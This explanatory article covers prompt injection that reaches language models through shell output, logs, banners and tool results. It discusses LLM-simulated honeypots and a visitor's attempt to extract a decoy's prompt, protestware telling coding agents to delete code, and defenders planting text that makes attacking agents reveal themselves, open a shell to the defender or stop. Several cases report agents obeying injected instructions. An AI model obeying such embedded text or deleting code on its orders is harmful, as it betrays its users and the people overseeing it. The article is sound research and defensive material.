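# Prompt injection through shells, terminals and tool outputs

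## How text from outside a chat window reaches a language model

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In the familiar cases, a person types the text into a chatbot's window. But programs also pass models command output, log files, source code, the greetings that servers send when a program connects, and the descriptions of software tools. Any of these can contain text that an attacker wrote. The possible harm depends on what the model can do with its output, and many models can now run commands on a real computer.

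### Models, agents, shells and terminals

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. The context is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. The context window is the limit on the number of tokens, counting input and output together. Apart from what the model learned in training, all its information about a task comes from the context. A file can therefore affect the answer only if it enters the context, and any text that enters can affect the answer, even if a stranger wrote it.

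A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is ordinary software, such as a program that searches the web, and a tool call is a short structured piece of text in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls the harness a "scaffold", while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format. The division of labor between model and harness matters for security because the model can only write a request to delete a file, and the harness either carries out the request or blocks it.

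Hanselman, in *What's the difference between a console, a terminal, and a shell?*, distinguishes the terminal from the shell, though many people use both words for the same window. The terminal displays text and passes on what the user types. The shell receives the typed line, acts on it and sends output back for display. Terminals also interpret control characters, which are invisible codes that move the cursor or erase a line. An agent with a shell often doesn't need a terminal, because the harness can capture the shell's output and put it straight into the context. A person and an agent can therefore run the same command and receive different text.

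### One turn of an agent

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. Bolin (2026) describes how it works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. One turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a software project's README file, its introductory document.

1. The harness and OpenAI's server assemble the context. A system message, the definitions of the available tools and some general instructions for the model come first. Then come a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder and shell. The user's request goes last.
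2. The model produces output, which is either a final message or a tool call. Here it is a call to the shell tool, with a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command and collects what it prints.
4. The harness appends the tool call and the tool output to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and produces another tool call or a final message. The turn ends with the final message.

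An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one turn. Each time, Codex adds new text to the end of the context and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the server can reuse computation it has already done. A sentence from the first command's output is therefore normally still in the context at the hundredth command. Earlier messages and tool calls also carry over into later turns. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may still include a sentence written by a stranger.

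Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the agent's decision as a function. With their symbols simplified, it is

T = A(S, U, H, C)

Here T is the next tool call (a tool's name and its arguments), or nothing if the agent calls no tool. A is the agent, S is the system instructions, U is the user's request, H is the history of earlier calls and results, and C is external content such as a web page or a document. The attacker Ying and colleagues consider can only add text to an input and cannot change A, S or the tools.

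That is enough for an attack, because T depends on all four inputs. S is meant to set the rules, U to set the task, and C to supply facts, but nothing in the function enforces these roles. Content that arrives as C at one step becomes part of H at the next.

### Why markers do not keep instructions apart from data

The formula has four separate slots, but the model receives one continuous sequence of tokens. Before each run, software joins all the messages and separates them with role markers, which are special tokens or labels that show whose message comes next. OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models, for example, defines five roles, including system, developer, user and assistant. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, stress that only these markers distinguish system instructions, user requests and tool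 outputs. The model processes every token through the same machinery, whether it belongs to an instruction from the user or one hidden in an email.

A role marker therefore influences which instructions a model follows but can't enforce the choice. Developers train models to give some roles priority over others, and this has an effect, but the model still infers what to act on from the text as a whole.

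In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained small classifiers to identify the marker from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. The researchers then tested text whose style conflicted with its marker. For user-style text inside a tool marker, one model's classifier put the probability of "user" at 88% and of "tool" at 9%, so style outweighed the marker. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

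Models do not obey every command they read. In one of the same group's tests, a plain injected command in a web page worked in 0–2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on the weakest. The disagreement is over how to interpret such low rates. A model might ignore the command because it recognizes the page as tool output, in which case rewording the command should not help, or because it has learned to spot common attacks, which a new wording could evade. Ye and colleagues think current defenses rely mostly on spotting common attacks, and cite human testers who reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

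*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compares prompt injection to a similar problem in databases, for which engineers found a fix. A careless website builds a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, by pasting a visitor's input into the code. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change what the query does. The fix is the parameterized query, in which the programmer writes the code with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database then treats that input as a value, whatever it contains.

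Willison wanted the same thing for language models, an interface with one parameter for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but injections in the input still worked. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture language models used at the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection. A database engine processes code and values separately, so a fix can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model processes both by predicting the next token. David C worries that the SQL comparison leads security engineers to wait for a fix that may never come, and prefers the older idea of a confused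 deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower ones tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do when tricked.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests an architecture meant to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a given word gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an order or to a quoted document. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so they differ from those of instruction tokens from the first layer on. To measure the effect, the researchers put a stray instruction sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the data, and scored each model on executing it only in the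 first case. ASIDE models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary models with the same training.

Attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the injection works, also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections but only from 45% to 36% on another. The tests used fairly small models in single exchanges without tools, and the method needs software that can identify in advance which text is data. It seems designers can build in much more separation than models usually have, but still far less than a parameterized query provides, where the equivalent failure rate is zero by construction.

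### Direct and indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French but followed an order inside the text instead. Adding a warning about such tricks to the instructions did not help. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. On 15 September, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon made it say absurd things by posting instructions at it. One of the first waves of prompt injection therefore came through Twitter posts rather than a chat window. On 16 September, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it.

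In all these cases the attacker supplied the input. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the model can still influence it while an innocent person is using it. The attacker plants instructions where the application is likely to fetch them, such as in a web page, an email or a code repository. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They argued that processing a stranger's text in an application like this resembles running a stranger's program.

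In direct injection, the attacker enters text as the model's own input, for example by typing it. In indirect injection, the attacker's text is in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In the notation above, direct injection adds to U, while indirect injection adds to C and leaves U benign. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists tool responses among the places where indirect injection can occur, along with web pages, documents and emails.

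Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker who hides instructions in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into ChatGPT. The instructions arrive as part of U without the user's knowledge. Since the attacker did not enter them, it makes more sense to call this indirect injection. Jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model, overlaps with direct injection but has a different aim.

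Neither definition requires a chat window. For example, a honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Some honeypots are simulated shells, in which a language model writes the replies to the attacker's commands. The attacker sees what looks like an ordinary command line, but each line they type reaches the model as input, so typing an instruction to the model there is direct injection. The attacker's text arrives as user input, but the attacker doesn't have a user's authority, because the model serves whoever runs the honeypot.

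In indirect injection, the user's request is honest, but the data the agent reads contains hostile text. This can happen when an engineer asks an agent to read a log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested debugging agents with cloud logs that contained such text.

### An agent reads a failed build

*Protestware for coding agents* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 involving jqwik, a library for testing software. The library's maintainer, who objects to generative AI, released a version that printed an extra sentence during every test run, telling coding agents to delete tests and code. Control characters after the sentence erased the line on a terminal, so a person watching the tests would not normally see it, but the full sentence remained in captured output.

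Suppose a developer whose project uses this version asks an agent why the build failed, and wants an explanation but no changes. At the first step, S holds the harness's instructions and U the developer's question, while H and C are empty. A sensible T is a shell call that runs the tests. The harness runs them and returns the log, which becomes C. The log contains a count of passed and failed tests, an error message and the maintainer's sentence.

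The model now produces the next T. It might call the shell again to open the failing test, or explain the error without another call, perhaps mentioning the odd line in the log. Either would help the developer. If it instead produces a shell call that deletes files, the injection has succeeded against the model, though a harness that asks for approval before deletions could still stop it. The log sits inside a tool marker in all three cases, and the marker does not determine which one happens.

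The maintainer was not a typical attacker, since the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. The account mentions no agent that carried out the order, but the order still fits the definition of prompt injection because the maintainer has authority over the library but not over its users' agents. *Protestware for coding agents* lists text from software packages, other than test output, that can also end up in an agent's context, including error messages, deprecation warnings, package descriptions, README files and comments in copied source code.

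## Injection typed into a shell that a language model simulates

A simulated shell is probably the clearest case of direct injection outside a chat window. A visitor who suspects that a language model is writing the replies can type messages to the model instead of commands. Few public records of this exist. The most detailed one covers a four-minute session in April 2026, in which the attempt apparently failed.

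### From a typed command to a reply

*GPTHoney* (Schroeder, 2024) describes one of the simpler designs. The visitor connects over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine, and the decoy accepts any username and password. For each command, the software sends the model a prompt, a history of earlier commands and the model's replies, and the new command. The prompt has the model act as a Linux terminal in a fictional financial, technology or healthcare organization. The software keeps one history per internet address, so a returning visitor finds the same machine. No command is actually run. When one real visitor told the decoy to download and run a script, the model made up a lengthy report of the download and of a failed attempt to run the script.

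Malhotra (2025), in *LLMHoney*, puts ordinary code in front of the model. A command then goes through these steps:

1. The SSH server reads one line of input.
2. The software looks the line up in a cache, a store of prepared replies to common commands. If the line is there, the visitor gets the stored reply at once.
3. Otherwise the software passes the line to the model, with a prompt and notes on the state of the imaginary machine, such as which files exist.
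4. The visitor receives the model's text as if a program had printed it, and the software logs the command and the reply.

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) surveys the published designs and finds them converging on a similar arrangement. A filter determines whether a command needs the model, fixed code answers the simple commands, and other components track the machine's state and trim the history. The filter is there partly to save money, since an attacker could run up the defender's bill on purpose. Automated visitors also send commands faster than commercial model services allow.

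In the notation introduced earlier, S is the prompt that describes the fake machine, U is the line the visitor types and H is the session so far. C is empty because the model fetches nothing, and there is no T because the model has no tools. This limits the harm an attacker can do by gaining control of the model. They can confirm that the machine is a decoy, perhaps extract the prompt, or use the model for their own purposes at the defender's expense, but they can't make it run a command. Malhotra similarly argues that an attacker can't break out of the decoy because there is no real shell behind the model to break into.

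On a real machine, a file's contents are stored on disk, and typing a sentence at the command line doesn't change them. In a design like GPTHoney, the only record of a file is the prompt and the history, and the visitor writes half of the history. Schroeder's prompt tells the model to consult the history so that its replies reflect earlier changes, and a file the visitor created can therefore still exist five commands later. But a false statement about a file enters the same history as the genuine commands, and the model has to distinguish them. Malhotra's separate record of files should reduce this problem for the facts it covers.

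### What defenders gain

Older honeypots trade realism against cost and safety. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a service with fixed replies, so it is cheap and safe but easy to recognize. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real machine, which is more convincing but costs more to run and gives an intruder something real to misuse. Cowrie, a popular open-source SSH honeypot, falls in between, with a fake file system and scripted replies. It does badly when a visitor types something its programmers did not foresee.

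A language model simulating a shell can attempt a reply to any input. *Honeypots and beyond* (Miłostan and Ślusarczyk, 2026), a talk from the Polish supercomputing center PCSS, adds that the model's replies vary, so attackers can't search for a fixed message, and that defenders can change the whole environment by rewriting the prompt.

It is less clear how much this helps in practice. Bridges and colleagues report a three-week deployment by Guan's group in which attackers averaged 5.83 commands per session with the best model and 2.96 with Cowrie. These averages exclude simple scanning scripts, which made up 99.2% of all activity. A clever reply makes no difference to a script that works through a fixed list, and such a script will never try to inject anything. Bridges and colleagues conclude that simulated shells are wasted on scripts, unconvincing to skilled people, and best aimed at AI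 agents that carry out attacks.

Estimates of believability vary widely. *LLM in the Shell* (Sladić, Valeros and Catania, 2023) tested shelLM, an early simulated shell used as a decoy, by asking human attackers whether each reply was fake. It reports an accuracy of 0.92. In a study by Weber's group, which Bridges and colleagues summarize, five computer science graduate students judged more than 1,400 replies from GPT-3.5 and found only 52% convincing. Long and compound commands caused particular trouble.

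The gap matters more than it may seem, because a single bad reply can reveal the simulation to a visitor. If errors were independent, a visitor typing six commands would see six convincing replies about 61% of the time at the higher rate (0.92⁶) and about 2% of the time at the lower one (0.52⁶). Real errors aren't independent, and both studies used models that are now old, but per-reply scores clearly make these systems look more convincing than they are over a whole session.

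### How visitors find out

Bridges and colleagues sort the clues that expose a honeypot into four groups: contents, behavior, missing functions, and combinations of features. Most of these clues predate language models.

A honeypot's contents reveal that it is a decoy when they don't match the machine it imitates. It might run several databases while posing as a small household device, or still have the default files that come with an open-source honeypot. One group wrote 20 signatures for such default responses and found over 19,000 honeypots on the internet. A language model can help by inventing varied and plausible files, but it can't hide which ports are open or how the machine handles network packets, because other software controls those. HYDRA's *Anti-fingerprinting*, from the documentation of a honeypot project that uses a language model, lists the details its developers fixed by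 hand. The greeting matches the Ubuntu version, the same kernel version appears everywhere, and the administrator's home directory contains the configuration files that normal use leaves behind.

Behavior includes both wrong output and wrong timing. Most of the models Malhotra tested took two to four seconds per command, which is believable for a search through a large disk but odd for a trivial command. Replies can also arrive too quickly, so HYDRA adds random delays to those. Schroeder wrote extra code for the command that tests a network connection, because a real machine prints the results one at a time, while the model delivers them all at once. Most of these systems still cannot simulate programs with a continuously updating display.

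Missing functions are harder to disguise. The model can write that a download succeeded, but no traffic leaves the machine, so a visitor can direct the download at their own server and check whether anything arrives. In *SBASH* (Adebimpe, Neukirchen and Welsh, 2025), one of nine people who tried a simulated shell for five minutes complained that the arrow keys and tab completion did not work.

Attackers do run such tests, at least on scripted decoys. *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* (Ullrich, 2026) mentions visitors who try to install software packages that do not exist, and Cowrie simulates the installation. The SANS Internet Storm Center looked at the last command in about 10 million Cowrie sessions, on the theory that attackers leave once they recognize a decoy. The most common was a request for the program file of the running process, which exists on any normal Linux system but which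 Cowrie reported as missing. Some scripts may end with that command whether or not they detect a decoy.

Combining features means feeding many weak signs of a honeypot, such as response times and available services, to a classifier. Language models can also do this. Bridges and colleagues cite Beekeeper, a system in which a model identifies what makes a honeypot unrealistic.

A honeypot that runs on a language model also has a weakness that no scripted decoy has, because it can reveal itself when a visitor asks what it is. Slides from a 2024 talk at the security conference hack.lu show this with Galah, a web honeypot of this kind. When asked in a web request whether the server was a honeypot, two openly available models replied that it was.

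### The HYDRA session of 6 April 2026

*The GLaDOS session*, the HYDRA project's own account, describes a visitor who connected at 13:37 UTC, while the decoy was posing as a machine that validates cryptocurrency transactions. Like most intruders, the visitor started by asking for the system version, printing the list of user accounts and looking through the administrator's home directory and login keys. They then tried twice to copy the command history to an outside machine, but both attempts failed because HYDRA does not support outbound connections.

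The visitor next asked for the copying program's help text, then asked again with a remark in English saying that a different word should replace the program's name wherever it appeared. HYDRA classes this as part of the attempted file transfer, but it looks like the first injection of the session. A real shell cannot follow such a remark, so a help text with the word swapped would have shown that something was reading English. The account lists the visitor's commands without the full replies, so the outcome is unknown.

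After that, the visitor turned to the special file that represents the machine's disk. They first tried to read it normally, and the model made up a plausible error message. They repeated the command with a comment claiming that the file contained lines spoken by GLaDOS, the artificial intelligence in the video game *Portal*, and then typed the claim without the command. Next, they claimed that the file held all previous messages of the current conversation. They repeated this claim as a comment, called the file a link to "our history", and finally asked again to read it.

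The statements about the disk file make a false claim about the file system, but don't tell the model to ignore its instructions. The visitor can introduce this claim because they write part of H. An ordinary read command is then supposed to make the model print the file's contents. If the model had accepted the claim, staying in character as a Linux machine would have meant printing the conversation, possibly including the hidden prompt. HYDRA reports that the model kept answering as a terminal until the visitor disconnected.

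The project's detector, PromptGuard, scored each line between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of injection:

| What the visitor typed | Score | Matching patterns |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary command to read the disk file | 0.15 | none |
| A claim that the file holds lines by GLaDOS | 0.60 | new instructions |
| A claim that the file holds all previous messages | 0.95 | new instructions, revealing the prompt |
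| A claim that the file is a link to the shared history | 0.85 | revealing the prompt |

HYDRA's account places a phase called "Recognition" between the reconnaissance and the file transfers, in which the visitor notices that the replies are too fluent for a real server and realizes that no real shell is there. The account gives no command for this phase, and the reason is the project's guess. The later commands show that the visitor was testing for a language model, since the remarks make no sense otherwise, but they don't show when or why the suspicion arose. The failed transfers explain it at least as well, because missing functions of this kind expose a decoy. The visitor may also simply test every unfamiliar server this way. HYDRA infers from the *Portal* reference that the person knew AI systems well, which is plausible but also a guess.

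This account comes entirely from one project's record of its own system. HYDRA calls the session one of the first documented injection attempts over SSH and counts it as a success for its design. No outside party seems to have examined the log.

### Recording the attempt or stopping it

HYDRA's *PromptGuard* explains that the detector checks each command against a set of regular expressions, which are text patterns. Each category of pattern has a set score, such as 0.95 for telling the model to forget its previous instructions and 0.85 for asking whether it is an AI. These values don't fully explain the scores in the session. The GLaDOS claim scored 0.60, although the only category it matched was new instructions, which has a set score of 0.90. The scores are best treated as a rough ranking.

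At 0.8 the detector's action is labeled "block", but it only writes to the log. HYDRA avoids a visible block mainly because it would reveal to the visitor that a language model is present. Attackers also often try several wordings, and staying silent lets the project record the whole sequence and use it to train detection models. The detector therefore protects nothing. Every injected line still reached the model, and only the model's own instructions kept it in role.

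A decoy can reject an English sentence without revealing itself by printing the same error a real shell would, which weakens the argument for silence. Cutting the connection or politely refusing would give the decoy away. Adebimpe and colleagues do roughly this with errors. Their software compares each input with a list of standard shell commands before anything reaches the model, to stop questions such as whether it is an LLM, and commands that don't exist get the usual "command not found". The HYDRA visitor's first input would be harder to catch this way because the English followed a genuine command. Whether the software caught it would depend on whether it checks the whole line or only the first word.

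In June 2026, Miłostan and Ślusarczyk showed a different kind of input check, which uses a language model. The model receives the visitor's line before the simulated shell does and labels it malicious if it is not a valid shell command or contains embedded instructions. The check's wording is the default in Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework, according to a copy of its source code on the site Glama. Because the model judges the line by its meaning, it should catch rewordings that regular expressions miss.

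The default check let one class of request through. The visitor typed a command for a program that runs language models locally and gave it a question to answer. This command is valid on a machine with that program installed, and it contains no order to ignore anything. To simulate the shell faithfully, the model has to produce the answer a language model would give, so the visitor gets a free chatbot. The PCSS team extended the check's prompt to cover requests to simulate a language model. According to the slide showing the result, the fix works "at least for this case".

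That caveat seems right. The original rule required valid syntax and no embedded instructions. Both requirements were reasonable, and the request met them. Other programs also take plain-language questions and return text, and a rule that names one of them may not cover the others.

LIMBOSH is a simulated shell that Johnson's group published in 2024. Bridges and colleagues report that it transforms the input and uses a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, trained to recognize prompt injection. A separate model context then checks the output. Adebimpe and colleagues call the transformation delimiting, meaning that the software marks where the visitor's text begins and ends. These marks can influence the model but can't control it, for the same reasons that role markers can't. The output check is more interesting because it can catch a reply that no real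 shell would print, even when the injection looked harmless.

Four security professionals tested LIMBOSH alongside a real Ubuntu server without knowing that either might be a honeypot, and three believed the simulated shell was real. This small test of realism provides little evidence of how well the classifier works against someone who knows it is there.

Many designs rely on the prompt alone. Malhotra reports that none of the tested models left their role, but the test consisted of 138 ordinary Linux commands, and the paper's abstract says that smaller models often produced out-of-character output. Adebimpe and colleagues make the stronger claim that a malicious user cannot override the system prompt. Ye and colleagues' evidence on role confusion contradicts that claim.

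### Other recorded visitors

Most visitors never suspect that the shell is simulated. Candela's *SSH LLM Honeypot caught a real threat actor* describes an intruder in a Beelzebub shell who downloaded several files containing known exploits, then tried to run a script that would have connected the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The intruder apparently believed the shell's replies throughout. Candela used the script to find the chat channel from which the attacker controlled the botnet.

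HYDRA's own traffic looks similar. Its *Key findings* cover 3,508 sessions, with average durations between 86 and 148 seconds depending on the kind of machine the decoy imitated. A single botnet, identifiable by its unusual way of writing a file path, appeared in 148 sessions. A person who spends four minutes arguing with the model that simulates the file system is an exception in such traffic.

Injection attempts do appear on decoys that imitate a server offering language models to other programs. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran such a decoy for *OllamaDrama* and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days. Most were automated discovery, but some were prompt injection or attempts to extract information. These visitors expected a language model, though the decoy had none, whereas the HYDRA visitor had to work out that a model was there.

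### Whether AI agents see through the decoys

If attacking agents are the natural target of model-run honeypots, it matters whether the agents recognize them. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honeyval* with decoys that imitate web services, so the results apply to shells only by analogy. They gave agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI a concrete goal, for example changing an administrator's password, on 16 simulated applications. The agents knew they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave.

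Averaged over all agents and models, the agents identified the model-run decoys 24% of the time and simple rule-based decoys far more often. They sent the model-run decoys an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones. Gemini CLI had a high detection rate, but it labeled real applications as decoys about as often, so its verdicts did not reliably distinguish the two. When the researchers instructed the decoys to attempt injections against the agents, detection rose to 50%.

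The reasons the agents gave were mostly replies that contradicted earlier ones, departures from the service's specification, and slowness. Slowness may be a weaker clue than the agents suggested, because Vero and colleagues found no clear correlation between how quickly a model responded and how often agents detected it.

Simulated shells also do worst at avoiding contradictions. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,032 sequences of three related reconnaissance commands, which were also run on a real Linux machine for reference. Another model judged whether each simulated reply resembled the real one and whether the three replies were consistent with each other. No attackers took part. The language models' replies were consistent in only 7% to 21% of sequences, compared with 45% for Cowrie, perhaps because it outputs so little. Replies also usually became less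 realistic as a sequence went on. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share judged to resemble the real machine's replies fell from 36% for the first command to 19% for the third. No model averaged more than 30%.

These figures look much worse than Honeyval's, partly because the setups differed. Honeyval's decoys received a full specification of the service they had to imitate, whereas *ReconPotBench* gave every model the same general prompt and no separate record of the machine's state. A design that stores files and addresses in ordinary code might do considerably better. An agent busy with something else may also miss a contradiction that a judge finds when asked to look for it.

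A study of scripted decoys gives that last possibility some support. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared attacking agents that differed only in their prompts. Agents without special instructions correctly identified 19% of the honeypots. Agents whose prompt explained the known clues identified 97%, and raised false alarms on the real service only 0.7% of the time. Both groups came across the telltale signs about equally often, so the agents without special instructions had mostly seen the evidence but failed to recognize it as deception. Honeyval's agents knew that a decoy was possible but had no such list of clues. Their 24% may therefore reflect what attackers currently tell their agents more than how convincing the decoys are.

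## Injection by servers into attacking agents

When an attacker's agent logs in to a machine, the machine's replies enter the agent's context. A defender who controls the machine can therefore place instructions in the banner (the greeting a server sends on connection), in the output of a command or in a file. In the notation used earlier, the attacker supplies S and U, and the defender writes into C. This is indirect injection, and it works the same way on a real machine, a scripted decoy or a simulated shell.

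Defenders have tried to use injected text to detect attacking agents, waste their time, stop them, and even take over the computers they run on. Cisco Talos argues that attackers who automate with AI give up stealth for capability, so defenders have more to observe and more chances to mislead them.

### Palisade Research's honeypot

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) set out to measure how often LLM agents attack real machines. They modified Cowrie, a scripted SSH honeypot, to present a vulnerable version of SSH, and changed its default users and outputs to make it more convincing. They put messages addressed to a language model in the banner, in the output of common commands such as the one that prints the system version, and in some files a visitor could open.

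Before launching the honeypot, the researchers tested several wordings on their own attacking agent, built on GPT-4o. An order to ignore earlier instructions worked less well than a message that seemed to come from the agent's user, a style they took from AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks on agents. The agent was also more willing to do a small extra task than to reveal its system prompt. The honeypot therefore starts with a small task, such as a made-up command that the visitor can complete only by answering a general-knowledge question. If the visitor complies, the next message is a question about its purpose and goals on the server.

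The honeypot also measures response time. In the internal tests, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, even to injected text. A person needs several seconds to read a message, think of an answer and type it.

Reworr and Volkov treat a quick and correct answer to the injected question as the sign of an agent. A curious human intruder who reads English might answer correctly, but not in under 1.7 seconds. Most of the scripted bots in the honeypot's traffic did respond that fast, but a scripted bot can't answer the question.

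Reworr and Volkov ran the honeypot on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that suggested sensitive systems, and had it listed in search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible agents, or roughly one per million. One of the 8 had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and did the small task, but did not reveal its prompt. Another also complied but often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands, and they suspect it was a human. The count of 8 therefore includes visitors who passed the injection test regardless of their speed.

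By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed agents, which had passed both tests. These figures count attempts, not separate attackers. A single address made more than 156,000 attempts, and the 14 potential agents came from seven addresses. Ten of the 14 came from just three addresses, and none of those ten was confirmed.

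The honeypot counts only agents that obey the injected text, so these numbers don't measure the share of attacks that AI agents carry out. An agent that ignores the text looks like any other bot. As models get better at resisting injection, the count could stay flat while the number of agents grows. The honeypot also covers only publicly reachable SSH servers, and Reworr and Volkov note that attackers with better-defended targets may use methods it doesn't record.

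### Mantis

While Palisade's messages make an agent reveal itself, Mantis uses them for sabotage. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, designed it to run alongside a machine's real services, on the assumption that the defender knows neither the attacker's model nor the machine's own weaknesses. A successful defense goes like this:

1. A decoy service offers an easy way in. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a web login page open to SQL injection.
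2. The agent finds the decoy and exploits it.
3. Mantis composes an injection and adds it to the decoy's next reply, in a form that terminals and browsers do not display to a person.
4. The agent reads the reply and carries out the defender's task.

Mantis injects its text only after an attacker exploits a decoy, partly because anyone who breaks into one is probably hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. The injected text therefore presents the defender's task as the last step of a nearly finished attack, which worked better than telling the agent to ignore its instructions.

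The defender can give the attacking agent one of two tasks. In the counterstrike, the agent runs a command that gives the defender a shell on the attacker's computer. In the tarpit, the agent searches a fake file system whose folders never end. Each listing can contain thousands of folder names, and the attacker pays for the model to read all of them. None of the tested agents tried to turn back, though a human would soon notice that something was wrong.

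Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. They repeated each setup ten times and allowed 30 rounds per attack. The agents broke into the machine in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. Mantis completed its sabotage in about 95% of the runs where it was used.

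All three machines were rated "very easy". The researchers chose them as the hardest case for the defense, because an agent that quickly finds the real weakness may never touch the decoy. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without Mantis, so testing the defense there would have shown little. The decoys still had some advantage on the easy machines, because logging in to the fake file server took fewer steps than exploiting the real weakness.

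Mantis failed mainly when the agent never received the injection. Some agents failed to exploit the fake login page and moved on to a real service. Agents that read the injection nearly always obeyed it, at least with 2024 models. Attackers who know about Mantis could tell their agents to avoid its decoys or could filter out its phrases. Pasquini and colleagues reply that this would require a person to take part in the attack again, making it slower and more expensive to run at scale.

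### A hostile server and a security tester's agent

The same method works against agents that security testers use, with permission, to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems, because those agents also read whatever a server sends. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) demonstrated this on CAI, an open framework for security agents developed by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics.

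In their main example, the agent first requested a web server's headers and found nothing unusual. It then fetched the page, which contained a description of a supposed vulnerability and an encoded command for exploiting it. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. Running the command would have given the server's owner a shell on the tester's machine less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server. The researchers intercepted the command before it ran.

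CAI's harness had wrapped the page in markers stating that the text was tool output and that the model should treat it as data. The agent followed the page's instructions anyway. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the markers helped the attack because the model took them as a sign that the content was trustworthy. But they report no comparison of runs with and without the markers, so their example shows only that the markers failed. That failure is unsurprising given Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can outweigh its role marker.

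Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded. They added four defenses: an isolated container for the agent, a filter on web responses, a block on saving suspicious scripts, and checks on the model's input and output. With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The defenses are probably weaker than this result suggests, because the filter on web responses searches for a phrase that appears in the researchers' own attack pages. The researchers call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to create ways around it.

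### The objection to hacking back

The Mantis counterstrike is a form of hacking back, which means breaking into an attacker's computer in response to an attack. A defender might argue that they only put text on their own machine and that the attacker's agent ran the command itself. This argument seems weak to me, since the text's only purpose is to gain control of someone else's computer.

Intruders often work from machines they have hijacked, so a defender who counterattacks could break into another victim's system. Mantis also can't distinguish a criminal's agent from an authorized tester's, because both exploit its decoys.

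Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems. They ran Mantis only in isolated test environments and presented the tarpit as the more widely usable option. A careful attacker can also weaken the counterstrike by running the agent in a sandbox, where a shell gives the defender very little. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) described Mantis's active mode and similar work as "not generally applicable" because it can count as hack-back.

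### Text that makes an agent stop

A newer defense triggers the model's own safety measures instead of targeting the attacker's computer. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested short texts on forbidden subjects, hidden in a decoy password store. When an attacking agent reads the text, the model refuses to continue or its provider cuts off the request. This only partly fits the definition of prompt injection, because the agent stops without doing what the text asks. Some of the texts also include standard injection wording, which often made them more effective.

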